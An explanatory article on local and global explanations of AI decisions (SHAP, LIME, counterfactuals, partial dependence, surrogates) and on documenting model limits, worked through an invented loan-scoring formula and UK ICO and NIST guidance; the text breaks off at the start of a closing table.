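# Local and Global Explanations of AI Decisions for Affected People and Human Supervisors, and Documentation of Where a Model Should Not Be Used

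## What local and global explanations are, and who needs which

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank and classify people. Those people often want to know why they got a particular result, and so do the staff who have to act on it. A *local explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output in one case, such as why a bank's system scored an applicant too low for a loan. A *global explanation* is an account of how the model behaves across all the cases it handles, such as which inputs generally raise or lower a score, and how strongly.

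Local and global explanations both describe what a model computes. They do not show whether the model was fit to handle the case; the evidence for that comes from testing. The model's *operating limits* are the inputs, populations and settings for which such evidence exists, and the organisation that built the system usually knows them best. People need documentation of these limits alongside explanations, because they can receive a correct explanation of a decision that the model should never have made.

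### A loan refusal at both levels

Take a bank that scores loan applications with this invented formula:

score = 50 + 0.5 × (income − 40) − (debt ratio − 30) − 10 × (missed payments)

Income is in thousands a year, the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on debts, and the missed payments are those on the applicant's credit record. The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and half a missed payment, and scores 45. One woman applies with an income of 36, a debt ratio of 38 and one missed payment. Her score is 50 − 2 − 8 − 10 = 30, so the bank turns her down.

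A local explanation can divide up the 15 points that separate her from the average applicant. Earning 4 thousand less than average takes away 2 points. Her debt ratio, 8 percentage points above average, takes away 8, and her one missed payment, compared with an average of 0.5, takes away 5. An explanation that gives each input a positive or negative share of the difference is called a *feature attribution*. The division is easy here because the formula is a sum. For models that aren't sums, researchers have borrowed Shapley values from game theory.

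For a global explanation, the bank can repeat this calculation for every applicant and average the sizes of the contributions, ignoring whether they help or hurt. Suppose the averages are 8 points for income, 6 for debt and 6 for missed payments. Income then matters most across all applicants, although it matters least for her. Both rankings are correct. An average of 8 points, at half a point per thousand, means that applicants' incomes differ from the mean by 16 thousand on average, while hers differs by only 4 thousand. The global ranking depends on who applies as well as on the formula. If all applicants earned about 40 thousand, income would rank last under the same model.

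People who confuse the two levels draw false conclusions. A clerk who knew only the global ranking might tell the applicant that she was refused because of her income, but with an average income she would have scored only 32 and still been refused. The applicant could make the opposite mistake and conclude from her own letter that income hardly counts, but somebody with the same debts and missed payment who earned 60 thousand would have scored 42 and got the loan. Microsoft's design pattern for local explanations lists among the common pitfalls a design that leads users to think the explanation might apply to other decisions too. For global explanations, Microsoft's *Pattern 11B* warns against text too generic to explain the system in question and text that misrepresents how the system works, and advises consulting an expert who can check.

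### Explanations for a group of cases

An explanation can also cover a group of similar cases, which falls between a single case and the whole population. Suppose the bank wants to know why it refuses people with ordinary incomes, and has three such applicants on file. One is the woman above. The second has an income of 42, a debt ratio of 37 and one missed payment, and scores 34. The third has an income of 38, a debt ratio of 42 and no missed payments, and scores 37. Across the three, the average size of the contribution is 9 points for debt, 5 for missed payments and a little over 1 for income. A branch manager could learn from this that debt is the largest factor for refused applicants in the middle of the income range, which the bank-wide ranking would not have shown.

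Sources disagree on whether an explanation of a group of decisions counts as local. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts explanations of "a subset of decisions" as local, along with explanations of a single decision. *Global vs Local Explanations* (Pratesi and Guidotti), an entry in a research handbook, uses the word only for explanations of a single decision. But the method it describes explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour on similar cases, so the result describes those cases too, and a reader would need to know how wide a range of cases it covers.

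Some models provide both global and local explanations. Pratesi and Guidotti give the example of a decision tree that recommends whether to play tennis. The first branch depends on the weather outlook. If the day is sunny, the tree recommends playing when humidity is normal and not playing when it is high. The whole tree is the global explanation, and a single path through it (sunny, normal humidity, so play) is a local one. The loan formula also provides both, since anyone can read it as a whole or put one applicant's numbers into it. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable and give decision trees and regression models as the most common examples.

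With other models, somebody has to produce the explanation afterwards, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Such an explanation may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computed. Pratesi and Guidotti consider global explanations of this sort hard to achieve, and available so far only for relational data, which is stored in tables. That seems too strong, because Phillips and colleagues list TCAV, a method for image classifiers that researchers use to estimate how far concepts people can name, such as a colour, influence the output. But a list of influential concepts explains much less than a tree that one can follow from top to bottom, so the disagreement depends partly on how complete an account has to be to count as global.

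### Four parties and their uses for an explanation

Four parties have a stake in the loan score. The applicant is the *affected person*, someone the decision is about, whether or not she uses the system herself. The loan officer is the *supervisor*, who reviews the system's outputs and accepts or overrides them. The bank is the *deployer*, and the company that built the scoring model is the *vendor*. Each uses explanations differently, and much of the guidance starts from those differences. A 2025 international technical specification, adopted by the US standards body INCITS (2026), also matches explanation methods to the objectives of different stakeholders.

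An explanation can help the applicant challenge the decision if she thinks the reasoning or data are flawed (*contestation*), or find steps that would get her a different decision next time if she thinks this one is sound (*recourse*). The UK's data protection regulator, called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until September 2026, separates these purposes in its guidance page *What goes into an explanation?*. If the record of her missed payment is wrong, her true score is 40 and the bank should have approved her. If the record is right, she will want to know what to change, and the list of points she lost on each factor is a poor guide by itself. She lost the most points for debt, but lowering her debt ratio to the average of 30 would have left her at 38, two points short. She needs to be told that a ratio of 28 would have been enough. A statement of how the inputs would have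 had to differ for the decision to change is called a *counterfactual explanation*.

A useful letter to her would give the score and the pass mark; the three figures the bank used and where it got them; what lowered her score, with debt first; the debt ratio that would have been enough to pass; and whom to ask for a review. It would leave out the bank-wide ranking, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to apply. It would also use plain words. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 discourages "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms" because they confuse people. The letter would also have to say that a system scored her. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI systems that affect them.

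The loan officer, who has to decide whether to let the 30 stand, needs the same local breakdown to compare with the rest of the file. If the applicant paid off her car last week, the 8 points for debt are out of date and the officer has a good reason to override the result. The global explanation helps the officer notice results that make no sense. For example, if an applicant who earns 60 thousand loses points for income, there must be an error in the data. The ICO adds that staff should understand a system's error rates and the statistical uncertainty of its results, and that training should prepare them to avoid both relying on the output too much and dismissing it out of distrust.

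A wrong explanation can do harm even when the output is right. Phillips and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who compares two faces with an algorithm's help and may reach the wrong verdict if the algorithm's explanation misidentifies the parts of the face that matter. They are equally wary of human explanations, and review experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made. A loan officer's fluent justification for an override is therefore weak evidence that the override was sound.

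The bank, as deployer, decides whether to buy the system, where to set the pass mark and which applications to send to an officer. One applicant's breakdown is little help with those decisions. The bank needs the global explanation, with the weights and the 8, 6 and 6, together with test results for the kinds of people who apply. It can then see, for instance, that lowering the pass mark to 35 would admit the applicant who scored 37 and still exclude the other two. The bank also chooses whether to use a model that people can read. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers believe readable models are less accurate, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they are just as accurate.

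The vendor tests and repairs the system, so it needs explanations of many decisions at once. If several applicants in a row each lost exactly 20 points for income, an engineer would suspect that blank fields had been turned into zeros, because the formula subtracts 20 only when the recorded income is zero. A deployer might notice the same pattern but would often have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers are nonetheless free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and not in the best position to spot risks.

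Vendors also have a reason to hold back. Phillips and colleagues note that explanations can expose proprietary details, and they ask how many explanations a user would need to understand the system. For the loan formula, one may be enough. If the letter prints the average applicant's figures beside her own, and she knows that the score is a plain sum, she can find all the weights by dividing 2 points by 4 thousand, 8 points by 8 percentage points and 5 points by half a payment. Working out most commercial models would take far more effort.

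### What the explanations leave out

Now suppose that the applicant is self-employed, and that nobody ever tested the model on self-employed people. Neither explanation changes. Debt still lowers her score by 8 points, income still leads the bank-wide ranking, and both explanations still describe the model exactly. But an employee's income of 36 thousand is a salary that will probably arrive again next year, while hers may be the profit of one unusual year. Nobody knows whether a score of 30 means the same risk of default in both groups, though it may well. The applicant, the officer and the bank can't find out from either explanation, because both cover only how inputs affect scores, and not whether people with those scores repay.

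The ICO's guidance covers this kind of information. It divides explanations into *outcome-based* ones, which clarify the result of a specific decision, and *process-based* ones, which an organisation uses to show that it governed the system properly throughout design and use. The guidance applies this division to six types of explanation. The table applies the six types to the loan, whose details are invented.

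| Type | Subject | Process-based, for the loan | Outcome-based, for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Why the bank chose a readable formula, and how it prepares its explanations | Debt cost 8 points, the missed payment 5, income 2 |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The vendor's role, and the bank's accountable team | How to request a review, and how long it takes |
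| Data | The data behind the decision | Sources and quality of the test data, and whom they represent | The 36, 38 and 1 on her file, with their sources |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and equal treatment | Results of tests across groups | Whether a similar applicant of another sex or ethnicity would also have scored 30 |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness | Error rates, outside validation, and the missing test on self-employed people | Assurance that the system ran reliably on her application |
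| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | The bank's assessment of likely effects | What the refusal means for her, and what might change it |

The ICO does not expect organisations to give everyone all six types of explanation. The choice depends on the context and the audience, which may include vulnerable people, children or outside auditors. The types are also less uniform than a table suggests. The ICO says the responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, entirely about process, though people still need to know how to get a review after a decision. Impact explanations often work best before the decision, when a person can still choose whether to take part.

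Outcome-based explanations are roughly the same as local ones, but process-based explanations differ from global ones. The ICO puts an account of how a model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs, which is clearly global information, on the outcome side of the rationale explanation. The process side is mostly a record of what people did, including which data they collected, what they tested and who signed off. The gap in testing on self-employed people belongs there, so an organisation that gave only outcome-based explanations could fully follow the guidance on rationale without mentioning the gap. The regulator also concedes that organisations may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, and suggests that they publish validation results and the uncertainty around them instead.

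### NIST's four principles and knowledge limits

Phillips and colleagues approach the same gap from the side of the system. They propose four principles for any AI system that is meant to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation. What suits an engineer may fail an applicant.
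- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output, which is faithfulness under another name.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

The need for an explanation to be accurate can conflict with the need for its audience to understand it. A full account of a complicated model may be accurate but useless to a layperson, while a short one she understands will leave things out. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the required level of detail vary with the audience. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from *decision accuracy*, which is whether the output was correct. A system can correctly refuse an applicant but give the wrong reason, or make a bad decision and accurately explain how it was reached.

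Knowledge limits is the principle that links explanation to operating limits, since the other three assume that the system is working within its scope. A system can reach its limits in two ways, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird too blurred to identify, the program should report that it found a bird but that the image quality is too low. Each reply is both an answer and an explanation. For low-confidence cases like the blurred bird, Microsoft similarly advises designers to consider communicating the uncertainty instead of a reason.

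The loan formula cannot detect that the self-employed applicant falls outside its tested range, because it takes in only three numbers, hers are ordinary, and employment status is not among them. A confidence threshold would not catch her either, because a score 10 points under the pass mark looks clear-cut. The vendor therefore has to state the limit in writing, for example in a *model card* (a short structured document on a model's intended use, tests, results and limits), and the bank has to act on it routinely, for example by sending self-employed applicants to an officer without a score. Phillips and colleagues word the principle in two ways, which differ on whether such applicants can still be given a score. In one version, the system *only operates* within its limits, so even a score with a warning attached would breach the principle. In the other, the system *identifies and declares*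 the cases where its answers are unreliable, so a score with a warning would be acceptable.

The report has sections on evaluating whether explanations are meaningful and whether they are accurate, but none on evaluating how well a system recognises its own limits, because little work on the subject was known when it was written. Describing a model's limits can also reveal something of its inner workings, which is a drawback for vendors.

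### Revisions since 2020 and 2021

The ICO's guidance dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*). The regulator wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as good practice rather than a statutory code (ICO, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*). The whole guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025 (ICO, *Explaining decisions made with AI*). No replacement seems to have followed. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers (UK government, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). In October the regulator still listed the explanation guidance among the work it was building on, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK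 ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. It is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which will draw on its March draft guidance (ICO, 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*). In early November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* still carried an article on what to expect from the code.

NIST has not revised its four principles. Its explainability page, updated in March 2026, still gives September 2021 as the date of the final report. Meanwhile, NIST has included knowledge limits in its work on documentation. Under item MAP 2.2 of its AI Risk Management Framework, it asks organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. NIST is revising that framework, according to a notice on its *Map* page. In July 2026, it released a first public draft of templates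 for vendors and others to fill in, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026).

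## How the two kinds of explanation are computed

Dividing up a loan score takes only subtraction if the formula is a plain sum. Most commercial models aren't sums, and the effect of one input can depend on the value of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Suppose the vendor adds an interaction to the loan formula, so that anyone whose debt ratio exceeds 35 and who has missed at least one payment loses 6 more points. The refused applicant, with an income of 36 thousand, a debt ratio of 38 and one missed payment, drops from 30 to 24. The average applicant, with a debt ratio of 30, still scores 45. Suppose also that 40% of applicants have missed a payment, 30% have a debt ratio above 35, and 20% fall into both groups.

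Neither her debts nor the missed payment alone would have lowered her score by those 6 points. An explanation of the score has to attribute those points to something, and common methods attribute them differently.

### Shapley values and the reference point

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To explain an applicant's score, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the gap between that score and a reference score as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named this method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers, reports that many consider SHAP the gold standard for explaining individual predictions.

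SHAP starts from the average applicant's score of 45 points and swaps in the refused applicant's figures one at a time. Her income lowers the score to 43, her debt ratio to 35 and her missed payment to 24, so the missed payment seems to take off 11 points. If the missed payment is swapped in before the debt ratio, the score goes from 43 to 38 to 24, so the missed payment takes off only 5 points and the debt ratio takes off 14. The 6-point penalty for the combination of the two falls entirely on whichever is swapped in second. SHAP therefore averages each figure's effect over all six possible orders. The debt ratio lowers the score by 8 points in three orders and by 14 in the other three, so its Shapley value is −11. The value for the missed payment is −8 and the value for income is −2. The three values add up to the 21-point drop from 45 to 24, with the penalty split equally between the debt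 ratio and the missed payment.

The general formula for the share of input *i* is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |S| is the size of the group. v(S) is the score of an applicant with the refused woman's figures for the inputs in S and the reference figures for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. For debt, S can be empty, income alone, the missed payment alone, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the differences are −8, −8, −14 and −14, which again gives −11. Lundberg and Lee show that when the score is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the formula for each input reduces to its weight in that sum times its distance from the average.

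In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe Shapley's proof that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. But the proof takes v as given, so it doesn't help in choosing the reference.

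That choice can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the bank compares the woman with someone who only just passed, with an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 30 and one missed payment. That person scores 40, so there are 16 points to divide. Income gets −2 and debt gets −14. The missed payment gets 0 because both people have one, so a letter based on this comparison would leave it out. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two inputs, and conclude that both explanations are valid because they answer different questions.

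The reference can also be a whole group. If the bank compares her with every past applicant and averages the results, the starting point becomes the average score, which is 43.8 because a fifth of applicants lose 6 points. The shares become −2, −10.7 and −7.1. This version mixes her figures freely with other people's, which can produce combinations of figures that no real applicant could have. The bank could instead average only over people who resemble her on the inputs already swapped in, but that takes far more data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which is rare in lending.

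Computing time is the other difficulty. Three inputs make 8 mixed applicants, but 20 make more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of the mixed applicants and estimates the shares by regression. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a much faster exact calculation for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending and medicine. They estimated that without it, precise values for one kidney-disease data set would have taken almost two days of processor time.

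The method can also keep interactions separate. For the loan, it would give −2, −8 and −5 for the inputs individually and −6 for debt and the missed payment together. This would tell a loan officer more than −11 and −8 would, because it shows that correcting either the debt or the missed payment removes the −6 penalty. Without the shortcut, the same calculation on the kidney data would have taken more than three years of processor time.

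Shapley values are useful to a supervisor because they show which factors raise a prediction and which lower it. Padmanabhan and colleagues use them to explain a model's prediction for one patient in a heart-disease data set. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.15, while a feature of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14. A doctor who saw only the final probability would miss both effects. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using the values to compare patients from different subgroups or to describe how an input affects risk in general.

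### LIME: a straight line near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave like a simple one close to a single case. The computer makes up cases by altering the real one at random, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model to the results:

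minimise Σ weight(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )² + complexity(g)

In this formula, z is a made-up case, f is the original model and g is the linear one. The weight shrinks as z moves away from the real case, at a rate the analyst sets. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the complexity term keeps it short, for example by allowing only ten inputs.

In the loan example, suppose seven made-up applicants match the refused woman except that their debt ratios run from 32 to 44 in steps of 2. Their scores are 36, 34, 26, 24, 22, 20 and 18, with the drop from 34 to 26 where the penalty starts. Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 make the applicant who matches her exactly count most. On the best-fitting line, the score falls about 1.5 points per percentage point of debt, and her predicted score is 25.1, a little above her true 24. A line through only the three applicants from 36 to 40 fits them perfectly,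 with a fall of exactly 1 point per percentage point, but does not reflect the penalty. Extending that line to the pass mark would suggest that she needs a debt ratio of 22, when 28 is enough. The wider fit is less exact but gives about 28.

LIME is therefore better for finding what the model responds to near a case than for finding how to get a different decision. It needs only the ability to run the model, often thousands of times per explanation. Using 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained each prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but explaining an image classifier's predictions took around ten minutes per picture. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME that uses the only set of weights that reproduces Shapley values. LIME's own weights don't reproduce them, and its coefficients need not add up to the score, as the 25.1 shows.

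The inputs a model uses for text and images may mean nothing to a reader, so LIME works with parts people recognise. It deletes words or greys out patches of a picture and records how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer can respond by stripping the headers and retraining the model.

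### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual search works backwards from the result that the applicant wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is the usual starting point for the method. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets it up as a search for new inputs x′ that reach a target score while staying as close as possible to the real inputs x:

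minimise λ × ( f(x′) − target )² + distance(x, x′)

The computer raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the score is close enough.

The refused woman would still reach the pass mark of 40 with either of the two changes that were enough under the old formula, a debt ratio of 28 or no missed payment. Either change also removes the penalty. Her attributions changed, however, which is one reason not to read them as advice. The missed payment has a Shapley value of −8, but she would gain 16 points without it, because the attribution is relative to someone with half a missed payment and assigns half of the penalty to debt.

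An income of 68 thousand would also get her to 40. To compare changes in different units, the 2017 paper divides each by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value. This doesn't work for missed payments in the bank's data, because most applicants have none and the median absolute deviation is therefore zero. The average deviation works instead. It is 16 thousand for income, 6 points for the debt ratio and 0.6 for missed payments. On this scale, the changes to the debt ratio and missed payments are both 1.7, and the change to income is 2.

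A mixed change is closer still. If her debt ratio fell to 35 and her income rose to 50 thousand, she would score 40 at a distance of 1.4, because reaching 35 also cancels the penalty. She may not find this easier than cutting her debt ratio to 28, since the distance formula measures how unusual a change is among applicants, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one of them. The 2017 paper suggests offering several different counterfactuals, and a bank could reasonably include both of these.

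The limits on what the search can change matter as much as the distance. The woman can't undo a missed payment, so a search for recourse has to hold that input fixed. A search meant to help her contest the decision should let it change, because "with no missed payment, we would have approved you" shows her which entry in her record to check.

Without limits, the results can be absurd. The 2017 paper tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, their score on an entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The first attempts changed race to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. After the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, some counterfactuals changed earlier grade averages to −1.6 or 8.4. Weighting the inputs by their spread fixed this and produced plain sentences, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would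 have an average predicted score." For the Black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race, which showed that the model was using it. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey newer search methods. They report that step-by-step searches like the original can stop too early, return far larger changes than necessary, or find nothing when a solution exists. Optimisation software can instead use the model itself and rules about what may change, such as "age can only rise", to find a change and prove that no smaller one would work. This needs full access to the model and can be slow for large models. Recent methods do most of the calculation in advance and return answers within milliseconds, fast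 enough for an officer to try out options with a customer.

Counterfactuals suit a letter better than any other method because the reader needs no knowledge of the model. A bank may worry that they help applicants game the model. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of people who move money into an account just long enough to pass a credit check. Its preferred remedy is a model that relies on inputs with a causal link to the outcome, because applicants who change those inputs also become better risks. Secrecy gives only weak protection, since applicants can learn a lot through trial and error.

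### Rules that hold nearby, and similar past cases

An *anchor* is an if-then rule that almost always leads to the same decision as in the case at hand, whatever the other inputs are. For example, anyone with a debt ratio above 35, a missed payment and an income under 62 thousand fails the loan test. The shorter rule "debt ratio above 35 and a missed payment" covers more people, but some of the high earners it covers pass. The trade-off is between *precision*, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision, and *coverage*, the share of all people to whom the rule applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed looking for the shortest rule with high precision. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the search as choosing the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough.

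The computer estimates precision by running the model on many made-up cases that satisfy the rule, and *MAnchors* cuts the time by reusing rules found for earlier cases. The estimate depends on how realistic the made-up cases are. Vidal and Ferry describe stricter methods that prove a rule for every possible input, though these need access to the whole model. A rule of two or three conditions can be used in a letter and helps a supervisor judge how likely the next case is to get the same decision, but it doesn't show the applicant what would have been enough to pass.

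The bank can also show past cases that the model treated in the same way. One applicant it refused earlier had an income of 42 thousand, a debt ratio of 37 and one missed payment. That applicant scores 28 under the new formula and closely resembles the woman. Another refused applicant, with an income of 38 thousand, a debt ratio of 42 and no missed payment, is a much poorer match. An officer can ask whether the first refusal looked right and whether anything distinguishes the woman's case from it. Finding similar cases requires a measure of similarity and a store of past cases, but no access to the model's workings. The bank can't put another customer's finances in the woman's letter, so it would have to invent a typical case or use this method only with staff.

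Vidal and Ferry also describe ways to choose *prototypes*, a small set of cases that together represent the data, sometimes with a second set of cases that the prototypes represent badly. The second set may be more useful to people learning to supervise a system.

### Permutation importance: shuffling one input

Global methods usually begin with the question of which inputs matter most. The simplest test is to destroy the information in one input and see how much worse the model gets. The vendor takes past borrowers whose repayment is known, shuffles their debt ratios among them at random, and runs the model again:

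importance = average error after shuffling − average error before

If the model classified 90% of borrowers correctly before and 81% afterwards, debt has an importance of 9 percentage points. The test works on any model without access to its interior, and requires one extra run through the data for each input and each repeat. It also requires known outcomes. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the result describes only those it accepted.

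A ranking of this kind also doesn't show whether higher values of an input raise or lower the risk, where an effect sets in, or which inputs interact, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. Each importance score describes only one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, recommend reporting the range of importance across all models that predict about equally well, since an input that one of them relies on may hardly matter to another.

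Shuffling can create impossible people. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its errors on them are poor evidence of how it works on real ones. The paper proposes restricted shuffles, which change only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. In a test with two strongly correlated inputs, the altered cases stayed among the real ones.

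*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a drawback of restricted shuffling. If the loan model also used monthly repayments, which rise and fall with the debt ratio, restricted shuffling would hardly alter either input, and both would look unimportant even if the model relied on them heavily. The result is close to what the vendor would get by dropping one of them and retraining the model. It is useful for deciding which data to collect but misleading for someone who wants to know what the present model uses. A vendor's document should therefore state which kind of shuffle produced its ranking.

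### Partial dependence and the people behind the average

A ranking leaves out the shape of an effect. To draw a *partial dependence* curve for debt, the vendor gives every applicant on file a debt ratio of 20, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the scores. The vendor then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on:

curve(s) = (1/N) × Σ f( s, the other inputs of applicant i )

With 1,000 applicants and 40 debt ratios, the model runs 40,000 times, which takes almost no computing time for a formula but may take a lot for a large network. The calculation requires representative data but no outcomes.

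For the loan, the curve passes through 45 at a debt ratio of 30 and falls by 1 point per percentage point, except for an extra drop of 2.4 points just above 35. This extra drop is an average across applicants. The 40% who have missed a payment lose an extra 6 points there, and the rest lose none.

The mistake gets worse when somebody uses the curve to give advice. The curve reaches the pass mark of 40 at a debt ratio of 35, so a clerk might tell the refused woman to aim for 35. She would then score 33 and fail again, because her own curve, with her income and missed payment held fixed, reaches 40 at a ratio of 28.

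In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed drawing a curve like hers for every person, and called the result an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, an input strongly raised the outcome for about half of the cases and strongly lowered it for the others. The average curve was nearly flat, as if the input had no effect, while the individual curves formed two bands running in opposite directions.

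They found a milder version in real data on house prices around Boston. On average, the age of the houses in an area made little difference to the predicted price. When they coloured the individual curves by the number of rooms, they saw that the predicted price rose with age in areas of larger homes and fell with age in areas of smaller ones. For the loan, the vendor could draw one curve for applicants with a missed payment and another for those without. But that works only if someone thinks to split the data by missed payments, so publishing the individual curves first is safer.

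Like shuffling, partial dependence creates impossible people, because it gives everyone every debt ratio. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) mostly avoid this. The vendor cuts the range into narrow bands, moves only the people already in each band from its lower edge to its upper edge, averages their changes in score, and adds up the averages across bands. If half of the applicants with debt ratios near 35 had missed a payment, the ALE curve would drop by 3 points there instead of 2.4, but this would still be an average of people who lose 6 points and people who lose nothing.

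### Averages of Shapley values

A vendor with Shapley values for many applicants can average their sizes for each feature to get a global ranking. For the original loan formula, the averages were 8 for income and 6 each for debt and missed payments. The interaction raises the averages for debt and missed payments to 6.6, because a fifth of applicants lose an extra 3 points on each. A penalty that can decide a person's application therefore adds only 0.6 points to each of two averages in the ranking.

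Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting every person's value as a dot instead of showing only the average. In data on deaths among US adults, this let them find risk factors that affected few people, but severely. On such a plot, the penalised loan applicants would stand apart. The plot needs a local explanation for every person. These explanations take little computation for tree models and plain sums, but may take too much for other models.

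There are also different ways to average. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows that an input's direct effect and its share of an interaction can cancel out before averaging. In its example, the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, measured against a reference of zero for both, gets a Shapley value of zero for x₁, even though x₁ affects the result both directly and through the interaction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the signs in the average but divides up the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the result shows how much each input adds to accuracy. With ordinary loan scores, keeping the signs would be useless because the contributions of high and low incomes would cancel out, and income would appear not to matter.

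### Surrogates, and models that people can read

A *surrogate* is a simple model trained on a complicated model's decisions in order to imitate it. The aim is usually to match as many of those decisions as possible while keeping the surrogate small. A surrogate for the loan model might refuse anyone with a missed payment and a debt ratio above 35, and approve everyone else. It would reproduce the woman's refusal, but it would approve the applicant with a debt ratio of 42 and no missed payments, whom the bank refused with a score of 37. A vendor who publishes a surrogate should say how often it matches the real model's decisions and for whom it doesn't. Anyone who uses it to explain a single decision should first check that the two models give the same result in that case.

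Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that agree with the original model on a sample from *faithful* ones that agree with it everywhere. For a forest of decision trees, one can compute the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same decisions. The calculation is hard in the worst case, and the tree may be too big to read, but it is certain to match the forest.

The other way to remove that doubt is to use a model that people can read, such as a points system, a short list of rules or a small tree. The loan formula is still readable, even with its penalty. Vidal and Ferry recommend such models wherever they perform well enough. According to their survey, many different models often predict about equally well, so a readable one may be among them, and optimisation software can now search for it directly. One recent method for linear models handles up to 100,000 candidate inputs. A hybrid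 can also use readable rules for the cases they cover and a complicated model for the rest.

A readable model can still give a wrong picture of the world. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When they made the relationship moderately curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant inputs, and a tree-based model did so to a lesser extent. The linear model's weights described exactly what it computed, but a doctor who took them as facts about health would have been wrong. An exact description of the model is enough for a loan officer who needs to know why a score came out as it did, but not for a researcher who wants to learn what causes default.

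### Choosing a method for a letter, a screen or a document

Padmanabhan and colleagues arrange their guide by type of method, but they also match common clinical questions to methods for answering them. It is better to start with the question than with the method that comes with the software. The table below also pairs methods with questions, and it adds whether each method suits the letter, the supervisor's screen or the vendor's document.

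| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
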